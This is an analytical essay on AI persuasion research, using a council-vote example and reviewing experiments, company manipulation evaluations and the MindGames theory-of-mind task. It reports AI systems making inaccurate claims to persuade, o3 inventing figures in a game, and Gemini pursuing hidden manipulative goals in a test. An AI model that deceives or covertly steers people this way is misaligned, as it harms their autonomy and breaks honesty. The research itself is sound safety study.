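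If the two abilities are separate, an AI could also be better at planning than at persuasion. Working out the chair's best order of votes is a short calculation that computers could do long before they could hold a conversation. A computer lacks the information the calculation needs, but the chair may already have it after ten years on the council. She could type in nine rankings and her guess about the library supporters, and get back an order of votes that gets the park approved without the AI persuading anyone.

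## The view that access and chance matter more than skill

According to the third view, large social outcomes depend mostly on luck and on access, which means having a position that other people have to deal with and the attention of those who decide. For example, the finance chair can use an order of votes that a computer worked out because she decides what the council votes on. A resident who worked out the same order could only suggest it to her. If this view is right, neither persuasion skill nor planning skill predicts outcomes well, and it matters much less whether one carries over to the other.

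This view is compatible with either of the other two because it is about what determines outcomes. Persuasion and planning could be one ability or two, and in either case skill might rarely decide the outcome.

### Whether social skill has a low ceiling

Tasks differ in how much a very skilled player can gain over a competent one. Two people who know tic-tac-toe well will always draw, so more skill doesn't help them, but the best chess players beat almost everyone else. Chess also has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a result within hours. Social planners have none of these advantages, which is the main reason to think that skill beyond competence helps them little.

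Chance alone can limit how often even a perfect planner succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the regional government cuts the town's grant before the budget vote, which would kill the park whatever the resident does. A resident who would otherwise succeed 40% of the time has a 20% chance overall, and a perfect planner has a 50% chance. Skill still helps a lot, but a single result is weak evidence of how skilled the resident is.

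Slow feedback makes it hard even to approach the ceiling. Suppose a new tactic raises the chance of winning an annual budget vote from 50% to 60%. The resident would need nearly 200 votes, and therefore nearly 200 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test.

History also does little to show whether skill or chance matters more. Someone who rises to power once may have great talent or may have been the right person at the right time. Few politicians have done it more than once, but a political career takes decades, so even an extraordinarily talented politician would seldom get a second chance.

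Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, treats both predictions as false or soon to be. AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, though giving away part of that bonus is at most a mild case of acting against one's interests.

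The persuasion experiments also show why it is risky to infer a ceiling from human performance. Within each group of human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, effects varied little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points. The AI systems averaged 13.9, well above the ceiling of around 10 points that the human results alone might have suggested. However, much of that advantage came from writing speed, which would matter less in a council campaign.

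### Getting people to listen

Someone has to agree to listen before a persuader can change their mind. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) call these two steps "receive" and "accept" and estimate the cost of both. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

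The researchers then looked for people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation, and 8,253 people saw it. Only 73 conversations, 0.9% of that number, reached a second message from the user.

Dividing the cost of a conversation by the lasting 5-point effect gave $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how the researchers recruited people. Their estimate for YouTube adverts was $100. But they assumed that only 1% of the adverts' survey effect would survive in the real world, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while assuming that all of the chatbot's effect would. Adverts would be cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot conversations if slightly more than 2% of their effect survived, and at the experts' median guess of 14% they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

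Adverts are also easier to scale than conversations. The cheapest conversations came from Prolific, a survey platform with about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

Newer models are better at the second step, persuading people once they are in a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. If a chatbot becomes 50% more persuasive, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third. But a more persuasive chatbot still has no effect on the 99% of people who saw the Meta advert and never had a real conversation.

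People may be especially unwilling to listen to an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the US and UK imagined a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about a political issue. It reports penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade. Because participants only imagined being contacted, the experiment can't show how many people would actually refuse to talk. Any penalty for using AI probably applies mainly before the conversation starts, since the chatbot in the 2025 tuition experiment was about equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or as an AI.

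*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that someone who wants a large total effect should usually worry more about reach than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

Suppose the council holds a referendum on the park, and the resident sets up a chatbot to argue for it. If 2% of voters talk to the chatbot, and support among them rises by 10 percentage points, overall support rises by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. In a town with 50,000 voters, that is 100 votes from 1,000 conversations. The table shows how the result changes with different invented assumptions.

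| Scenario | Share who take part | Effect on them | Effect on the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Twice as persuasive | 2% | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| Ten times the reach | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Vote takes place months later | 2% | 1.5 points | 0.03 points |

The last row uses roughly the rate of decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. At that rate, the resident would gain about 15 votes. Even 100 votes will decide a referendum only if it is very close, and the resident has little control over how close it is.

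### When people do listen

Getting people's attention is not always enough to persuade them. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In the new studies, canvassers talked to voters at their front doors, so the voters did receive the message.

The best estimate of campaigns' effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Personal contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). The existing experiments alone suggested that contact close to the election persuades about one voter in 800. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, also consider sizable persuasive effects very unlikely in real elections.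 They warn that studies that isolate one part of a campaign probably overstate its effect.

These results count against the simplest version of the third view, in which getting people's attention is the only obstacle to persuading them. Kalla and Broockman think that by the time of a general election, most voters have a party to guide them and have already absorbed whatever information they care about. A canvasser can get ten minutes of their attention and still have nothing new to tell them. In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla tested 291 messages during the 2020 presidential election and found that information about a candidate persuaded voters more when they knew less about that candidate.

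Campaigns did better when voters had no party label to go by. In a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia, canvassing had raised support for a candidate by about 11 points when voters were surveyed a week later. The estimate was still 9 points just before the election, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The meta-analysis also found clear effects in votes on ballot measures. A referendum on a disused bus depot is more like these contests than a presidential election, so the resident can reasonably hope to persuade more than one voter in 800.

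Early contact also worked in general elections, but the effect faded. Canvassing in Ohio in August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. The gain had disappeared by election day, and canvassing closer to the election had no detectable effect.

The other exceptions came from campaigns that put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters and opposed candidates with unusual weaknesses. In North Carolina, for example, canvassers left flyers attacking the governor's support for an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that the flyers won over black voters but put off white voters, which the canvassing group had not predicted. The group then removed many white voters from its list. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, using experiments to choose whom to canvass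 produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

Choosing whom to talk to is part of planning, so these cases are evidence that planning skill can matter where persuasion alone achieves little. The evidence is not strong, because the studies used weaker methods than the main experiments, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the results could be flukes. The strategy also took more money and expertise than most campaigns have. But the near-zero average is not evidence against planning either, because most of the experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, not the effect of a candidate changing position or getting better media coverage.

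Rivals can reduce the effect further by running their own chatbots. If opponents of the park run one that also reaches 2% of voters and moves them by 10 points, the two campaigns roughly cancel out. If the resident's chatbot moves people by 12 points instead of 10, the net gain is only 0.04 points, or 20 votes.

This cancelling does not explain the near-zero results in the field experiments, because researchers randomly assigned individual voters to hear the message or not. A rival who did not know the assignments could not reply to only one group. Retaliation by rivals is therefore a separate reason to expect small effects from a whole campaign.

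When both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it may gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which views their models will argue for. Like the finance chair, they would have power because others need something they control. But positions like these often result from earlier planning, so an observer who attributes the chair's success to her position may overlook the ten years she spent getting it.

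### Whether reach can replace planning

If exposure matters more than persuasiveness, AI could still have a large advantage, because it can hold a huge number of conversations at once. The resident has to recruit people for each conversation, but the company behind a popular assistant already has users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If half the town's voters discussed the park with such an assistant, and the lasting effect on them was only 1.5 points, overall support would rise by 0.75 points, almost four times the immediate effect of the resident's chatbot.

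Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors who gained control of widely used AI systems could use them to run mass persuasion campaigns. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) gives a more sceptical forecast, that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. But it also warns about control of the technology, particularly the risk that governments could build their preferred narratives into AI.

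Reach could also make some planning unnecessary. A resident with time for three meetings has to work out which councillors to see, whereas an AI could talk to all nine and to thousands of their constituents. It could learn from those conversations which groups are persuadable, instead of running expensive experiments first. When people influence one another, though, reach could replace planning only if several other conditions were also met.

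One assumption is that the outcome can be reached by adding up individual decisions, as in a referendum. Suppose instead that five councillors like the park, but each will vote for it only if sure that the other four will. Separate conversations could convince all five that the park is a good idea and still leave each waiting for the others. An AI that talks to all of them is well placed to collect conditional promises and announce them together. But doing so is itself planning, and the councillors would have to trust the AI's account of what their colleagues had promised.

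The effects on people outside the conversations also can't be too negative. In the referendum example, the resident gains 100 votes from 1,000 conversations. That gain disappears if one conversation in ten loses the campaign a supporter elsewhere, perhaps because someone complains to a neighbour about a chatbot lobbying them. If each new supporter wins over one friend, the gain doubles. Researchers who survey only the participants can't tell these cases apart.

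The AI also needs time to learn from its mistakes. If it talks to every voter on the same evening, it cannot use the first hundred conversations to improve the rest, and an argument that annoys people will annoy them throughout the town. Talking to people in stages would fix this, but the AI would then have to decide whom to approach first, and the people it talks to first would have time to warn others.

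Finally, the AI has to keep its advantage in how many people it can reach. Platforms can use verification checks to keep it out, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect such barriers to increase as AI improves. Rivals can also start using similar systems, and a voter who might spend 14 minutes discussing the park with one chatbot is unlikely to do the same with twenty more.

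## What tests of single conversations measure

Persuasion experiments avoid the problem of getting people to listen by paying them to take part. They measure how far one conversation moves an opinion, and most of them follow roughly the same steps:

1. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "the council should turn the bus depot into a park", on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns each participant to a persuader or to a control group.
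3. The participant and the persuader have a short text conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. Researchers compare the final ratings of the two groups, adjusting for the initial ones.

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 45, and the persuaded group finishes at 58 while the control group finishes at 46. The persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings, 12 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the persuader with all 13 points of the increase, including one that came from something else, such as people thinking harder about the question the second time. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, they had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the effect also excludes any change that comes from simply having a conversation.

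A 12-point average effect could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. Suppose the three undecided councillors all start at 45 and vote for the park if they end up above 50. The resident wins all three votes in the first case, but has only about a 10% chance of winning the two the park needs in the second. The expert comparison gives some information about how many people changed sides. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

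### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design to compare 19 AI models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and covered 707 political issues.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power adds only an estimated 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

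The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the target's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which was at least as good as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Overall, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The method needs a huge number of examples with known results, and a town council votes on far too few budgets to provide them.

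Instructions also affected persuasiveness. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The difference is 27%, or just over 2 points. Two techniques that depend more on understanding the target did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the target's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

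The researchers personalized some models by giving them the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and others by training them on details such as age and party. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. If knowing the target adds so little, a system can score very well without being good at finding out what people want. But the participants had no secret interests for a model to discover, and knowing what a councillor has promised a developer is much more useful than knowing her age and party.

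The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate. Instructing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced that share from 78% to 62%. The errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

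### AI against experts and adverts

In the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people with increasingly strong credentials in persuasion. One group had advanced through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

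| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The last two rows come from separate analyses. In a combined analysis, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

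When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and length, its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The limited AI was still as persuasive as the best group of humans, so speed and length explain its lead, but not why it was persuasive in the first place.

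AI also outperformed humans at persuading people to donate money. In the final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The gap in the current version of the paper is 14.7p, larger than the 10.8p that Clark, in *Import AI 462*, reported from an earlier version. The canvassers had to work by text, though, and the researchers caution that people may be more persuasive when they can speak or meet face to face.

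Chatbots have also persuaded people more than campaign adverts did, by margins that depend on the issue. Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The 20-point effect they found on support for in-state tuition is an increase in the share of people who supported the policy, not in the average rating, so it is not comparable with the numbers in the table. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, and the researchers had to use an estimate from an earlier study.

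The adverts lasted between 30 and 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the persuader and the amount of attention it received. A campaign choosing between the two can reasonably use it, provided the campaign can get people to have the conversation, but it shows less about skill than the contest with debaters does.

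### How long the effects last

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. A similar share remained after five weeks in the 2025 tuition experiment.

For the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time. After five to ten months, the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5% of its original size, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the AI's had fallen to 14%. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Among people in the donation experiment who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation with the AI or a canvasser did not detectably increase the share they gave.

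These results suggest that most of the loss happens early. If the effect kept fading at the first month's rate, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. A conversation about the park in the month before the vote could therefore be worth two or three times as much as one the previous spring. But the finance committee may settle the agenda long before the vote, so the resident has to decide which conversations can wait, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide when the conversation happens.

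The follow-up survey repeated the original questions, so it measured whether opinions lasted, but not whether people passed the arguments on or voted differently because of them.

### How AI companies test for it

Google DeepMind has the most thorough test of the three companies covered here. It added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas where severe risks seem most likely. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

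Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in each conversation, such as steering the participant towards a riskier investment fund. The control group read cards that favoured one side, which is a tougher comparison than a neutral chat. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Participants believed these choices were real, but the researchers had invented the organisations and products.

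The AI did much better than the cards on finance, somewhat better on public policy and worst on health. Without instructions to use manipulative tactics, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs about health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain do not predict results in another, although the health cards may have been more convincing than the others. Within politics, persuasiveness seems to carry over better from one issue to another. Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok generally the least on both of their issues. But if the result can change this much between investments and food supplements, it could easily change with nine councillors instead of one listener.

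Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one test only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that the company will study agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out tasks by itself. That could bring the tests closer to measuring social planning if the tasks involve other people.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. The risk ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are for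 cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which it defines to include election interference and coordinated campaigns. These are closer to strategic social planning than anything in a one-to-one test. However, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has not set any risk tiers, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. One reason to favor monitoring is that a campaign involving thousands of people is very hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but monitoring can detect a campaign only once someone has started it.

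xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a persuasion test in which the target is another AI. In a game called MakeMeSay, the model has 15 turns to get a second model to say a codeword. It may not use the word itself, and it loses if the second model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that it does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. Yet Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that, taken together, beat the debaters and canvassers. A model can apparently do badly at this game and still be very good at changing people's minds about policy, so different persuasion tests may not measure the same ability.

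None of these tests has more than one target at a time, and only Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments measured anything after the session ended.

| Test | Target | Outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One person | Opinion | One month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One person | Opinion, or a donation of up to £1 | Up to ten months later |
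| Chen and colleagues | One person | Support for a policy | Same session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One person | Opinion and small commitments | Same session |
| xAI | One AI model | Saying a codeword | Within 15 turns |

### Why AI was ahead

The best explanation for AI's lead over experts is that it supplies a lot of information quickly. Slowing the AI down cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, whereas their rating of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

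The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims (54%) to each debater's conversations, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. People's individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or came across as more human.

Chen and colleagues provide further evidence against a simple link between facts and persuasion. They tested the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use facts and evidence, and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change opinions more, but those that urged the target to do something did. The chatbots in these experiments wrote roughly ten times as many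 words as the participants, so the results cast doubt on whether facts are the best content for a long message but provide little evidence about whether long, fast messages are an advantage.

### What this would do for a longer plan

An AI that can give a well-informed answer in a second would help the park campaign when people have many questions and little time. In a referendum, it could answer thousands of voters in one evening. Before a council meeting, it could answer a late objection about drainage faster than a resident could find the report. In the expert comparison, AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about it. AI would therefore be more useful with sceptical voters than with a councillor who has dealt with the depot for years.

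Giving information would help less with getting supporters to act. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, giving information about the issue had one of the largest effects on opinions but the smallest on petition signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The paper also reports that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did. AI was effective at both changing opinions and increasing signing, but a councillor who already likes the park and has not yet proposed it probably needs a date and a draft motion more than additional facts.

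Speed and volume would help even less with choosing the steps. A model can't work out from facts about flood drainage, however many it has, that the finance chair has to agree first, or what an undecided councillor would accept in return for her vote. The knowledge it uses to produce those facts may help, though, because a model that knows about drainage probably also knows how council committees work.

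Some of what works in a single conversation could damage a longer campaign. In the expert comparison, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and nobody else was there to check. The most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 experiments made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, between six and seven, were inaccurate. If an opponent of the park has a 10% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching at least one in a conversation is about 50%. Across conversations with all three undecided councillors, the chance is close to 90% if the errors are different each time. Accuracy varied widely between models in 2026, so a more accurate model would run a much lower risk, though it might have to make fewer claims.

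A persuader that says a lot may reveal information that opponents can use. For example, the deadline for a regional grant is a good reason for an undecided councillor to support the park this year. But if she mentions it to a colleague who wants the library roof instead, he can remove that reason by getting the vote postponed until the deadline has passed.

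## Whether persuading well requires a plan based on what the other person knows

Before mentioning the grant deadline, the resident should consider what the councillor already knows, what she wants and what she will do with the information. That takes planning theory of mind, which means planning how to change what someone believes or does, using a model of what they know and want. Predicting where Sally will look for her marble is easier, because the child only watches Sally and doesn't have to influence her.

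A persuader might also succeed without a plan based on what the other person knows. Moore and colleagues tested this with the MindGames persuasion task, which the persuader wins by revealing some facts and withholding others.

### A game that punishes telling everything

Each game has three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target starts with only five. The persuader has eight short messages to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

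Suppose the bus depot could become a park, a market or a car park, and the resident wants the park. The councillor wants better flood protection, more local jobs and lower council tax. She gives a proposal one point for each effect she likes and subtracts one for each effect she dislikes.

| Proposal | Flood protection | Local jobs | Council tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Up (she doesn't know) | No effect | No effect |
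| Market | No effect | Up (she doesn't know) | Down (she doesn't know) |
| Car park | Down (she doesn't know) | No effect | Down |

Based on what she knows at first, the car park scores one point and the others score zero, so she prefers the car park. The resident then tells her that the park would improve flood protection and that the car park would weaken it. The park now scores one and the others zero, so she switches to the park. But if the resident also tells her what the market would do for jobs and tax, the market scores two and she chooses it instead.

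Moore and colleagues generated games with this structure by computer. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out. Guessing is risky because the target's values vary at random. One target disliked student achievement, so it liked a proposal less after hearing that the proposal would raise achievement.

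In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing, accepts every fact it receives and picks the proposal with the highest score, so rhetoric has no effect on it. If proposals tie, it keeps the one it preferred first. A persuader who asked what the bot knew and preferred, and then revealed the right two facts, would win every game. A persuader who revealed six facts drawn at random, with possible repeats, would win at most about 7.5% of the time. Moore and colleagues set the threshold for beating chance slightly higher, at 10%.

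### Where o3 failed and people did not

The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Its human competitors came from Prolific and earned a $1 bonus for each win. Later experiments replaced the bot with people, who first played a role with assigned values and then acted on their own preferences.

| Target | Condition | o3's success | Humans' success | Significant difference? |
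|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Yes |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. When it could see this information, its success rate rose significantly, to 65%. So o3 could work out which facts would change the bot's choice, but it was weak at eliciting the information it needed to do so.

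People did no worse in the hidden condition than in the revealed one, which is evidence against the explanation that o3 did worse in the hidden condition just because that condition is harder. People beat o3 when the information was hidden and lost to it when the information was visible. This is close to a double dissociation between finding out what a target wants and using that knowledge.

The human scores are unimpressive, though. Some people won every game they played and others never won. In the revealed condition, people asked the bot an average of 3.4 questions per game even though the answers were on their screens, so some of them probably didn't understand the instructions. This misunderstanding may explain part of o3's lead in that condition.

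In one published conversation that o3 lost, it opened by promoting a proposal that would speed up AI development and increase public trust. The bot disliked both effects, but o3 didn't ask whether it liked them until the fourth message o3 sent. After learning that it did not, o3 claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was much larger than its other effects, although effects in this game have no sizes. In another conversation, a person who won used the first two messages to ask what the bot was choosing and what it liked.

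An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern with o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports how many games each persuader was winning after each message. In the hidden condition, people were winning 0% of games after one message, about 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well after one message as after eight, so the additional messages don't seem to have helped them.

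o1-preview also revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. A persuader cannot take a fact back. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview revealed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened when it could see what the bot wanted.

### Winning people over without asking

With human targets, o3 no longer had a disadvantage in the hidden condition, even though it asked them fewer questions per game on average than it had asked the bot.

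| Target | Condition | Questions: o3 | Questions: humans | Facts revealed: o3 | Facts revealed: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
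| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading well does not require planning theory of mind. o3 showed no sign of this ability in the one experiment that required it, but it persuaded people at least as well as other people did. If they are right, a high score in a persuasion experiment is little evidence that a model can discover what a councillor privately wants.

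People are easier to persuade than the bot partly because they volunteer information. For example, a target who asks which proposal is best for the environment reveals what she cares about. People can also break a tie in the persuader's favour, while the bot always keeps its earlier choice.

But volunteered information cannot be the whole explanation. For each conversation with a role-playing target, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden condition, o3's facts would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, the same rate as the human persuaders' facts. If o3 had used what people volunteered to choose its facts well, those facts should have persuaded the bot too.

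Judged by their assigned values, the targets never did worse than the bot would have done with the same facts, and they did better in 19% of games. Some games contained an option that was better for both sides than the target's first choice, and the human targets were more willing than the bot to switch to it. This fits Binder's view of persuasion as finding an action that benefits both sides. A persuader can sometimes find such an action without knowing much about the target.

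Other ways to persuade people were to change what they cared about and to make things up. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that a proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and pay coastal towns a 2% royalty. The game specifies only whether each effect goes up, goes down or stays the same, so o3 must have invented these figures. The target had no way to check them, but a councillor could ask an official.

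Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that people tolerated, or were even persuaded by, the number of facts o3 revealed. Among role-playing targets, o3's advantage remained after they accounted for the number of facts and the length of messages, and longer messages were associated with less success. The 300-character limit also limited how much o3 could benefit from the speed and volume that explain AI's lead over experts in open conversation.

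The human persuaders also stopped planning when persuading other people. They asked the bot 6.1 questions per hidden game but asked people fewer than two, and the facts they shared with people would rarely have persuaded the bot. People who can plan around someone's beliefs apparently don't bother when ordinary conversation works well enough, so a persuasion experiment with a cooperative target may be a poor test of planning in both humans and AI.

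### Doubts about the test

The bot never volunteers relevant information. This is unnatural, and it may have hurt o3 more than it hurt people, because language models learn mostly from conversations in which people do volunteer it. But the bot also answers every direct question truthfully. A persuader who does well against it could still fail with the councillor with the secret promise, because she has a reason to lie.

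A more serious doubt is whether the models lacked an ability or just didn't use it. In the 2025 experiments, Moore and colleagues gave o1-preview an example of a well-played game, and its success rate in the hidden condition rose from its usual 10–20% to 60%. In another version, the model had to choose its moves from a menu that listed asking and revealing as options, and it won 80% of the time, about as often as it normally did with everything revealed. Each result comes from only 20 games, so the true rates could be as low as 39% and 58%, but even those are far above its usual rate.

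A plain hint that the persuader could ask questions did not help. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the menu. Models without extended reasoning asked more questions in the modified versions but won no more often, so they seemingly also had trouble using the answers. For o1-preview, the missing part was apparently the decision to ask first. Moore and colleagues reasonably consider that decision an essential part of theory of mind, but a developer who can prompt it by giving the model one worked example has little left to do. The 2026 paper does not report these variations for o3.

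Weak tracking of information is another possible explanation. A persuader may have to remember as many as 17 facts while working out how each message has changed the target's view. o3's score in the revealed condition shows that it can handle many facts when it is given them all at once, but doesn't show that it can collect them over several messages. Moore and colleagues accept that their results cannot separate poor tracking or poor multi-step planning from a lack of theory of mind.

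The bot also depended on GPT-4o to recognise questions and facts in each message. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed something. Such errors would add noise, but they probably do not explain o3's failure in the hidden condition, because o3 did well in the revealed condition with the same software.

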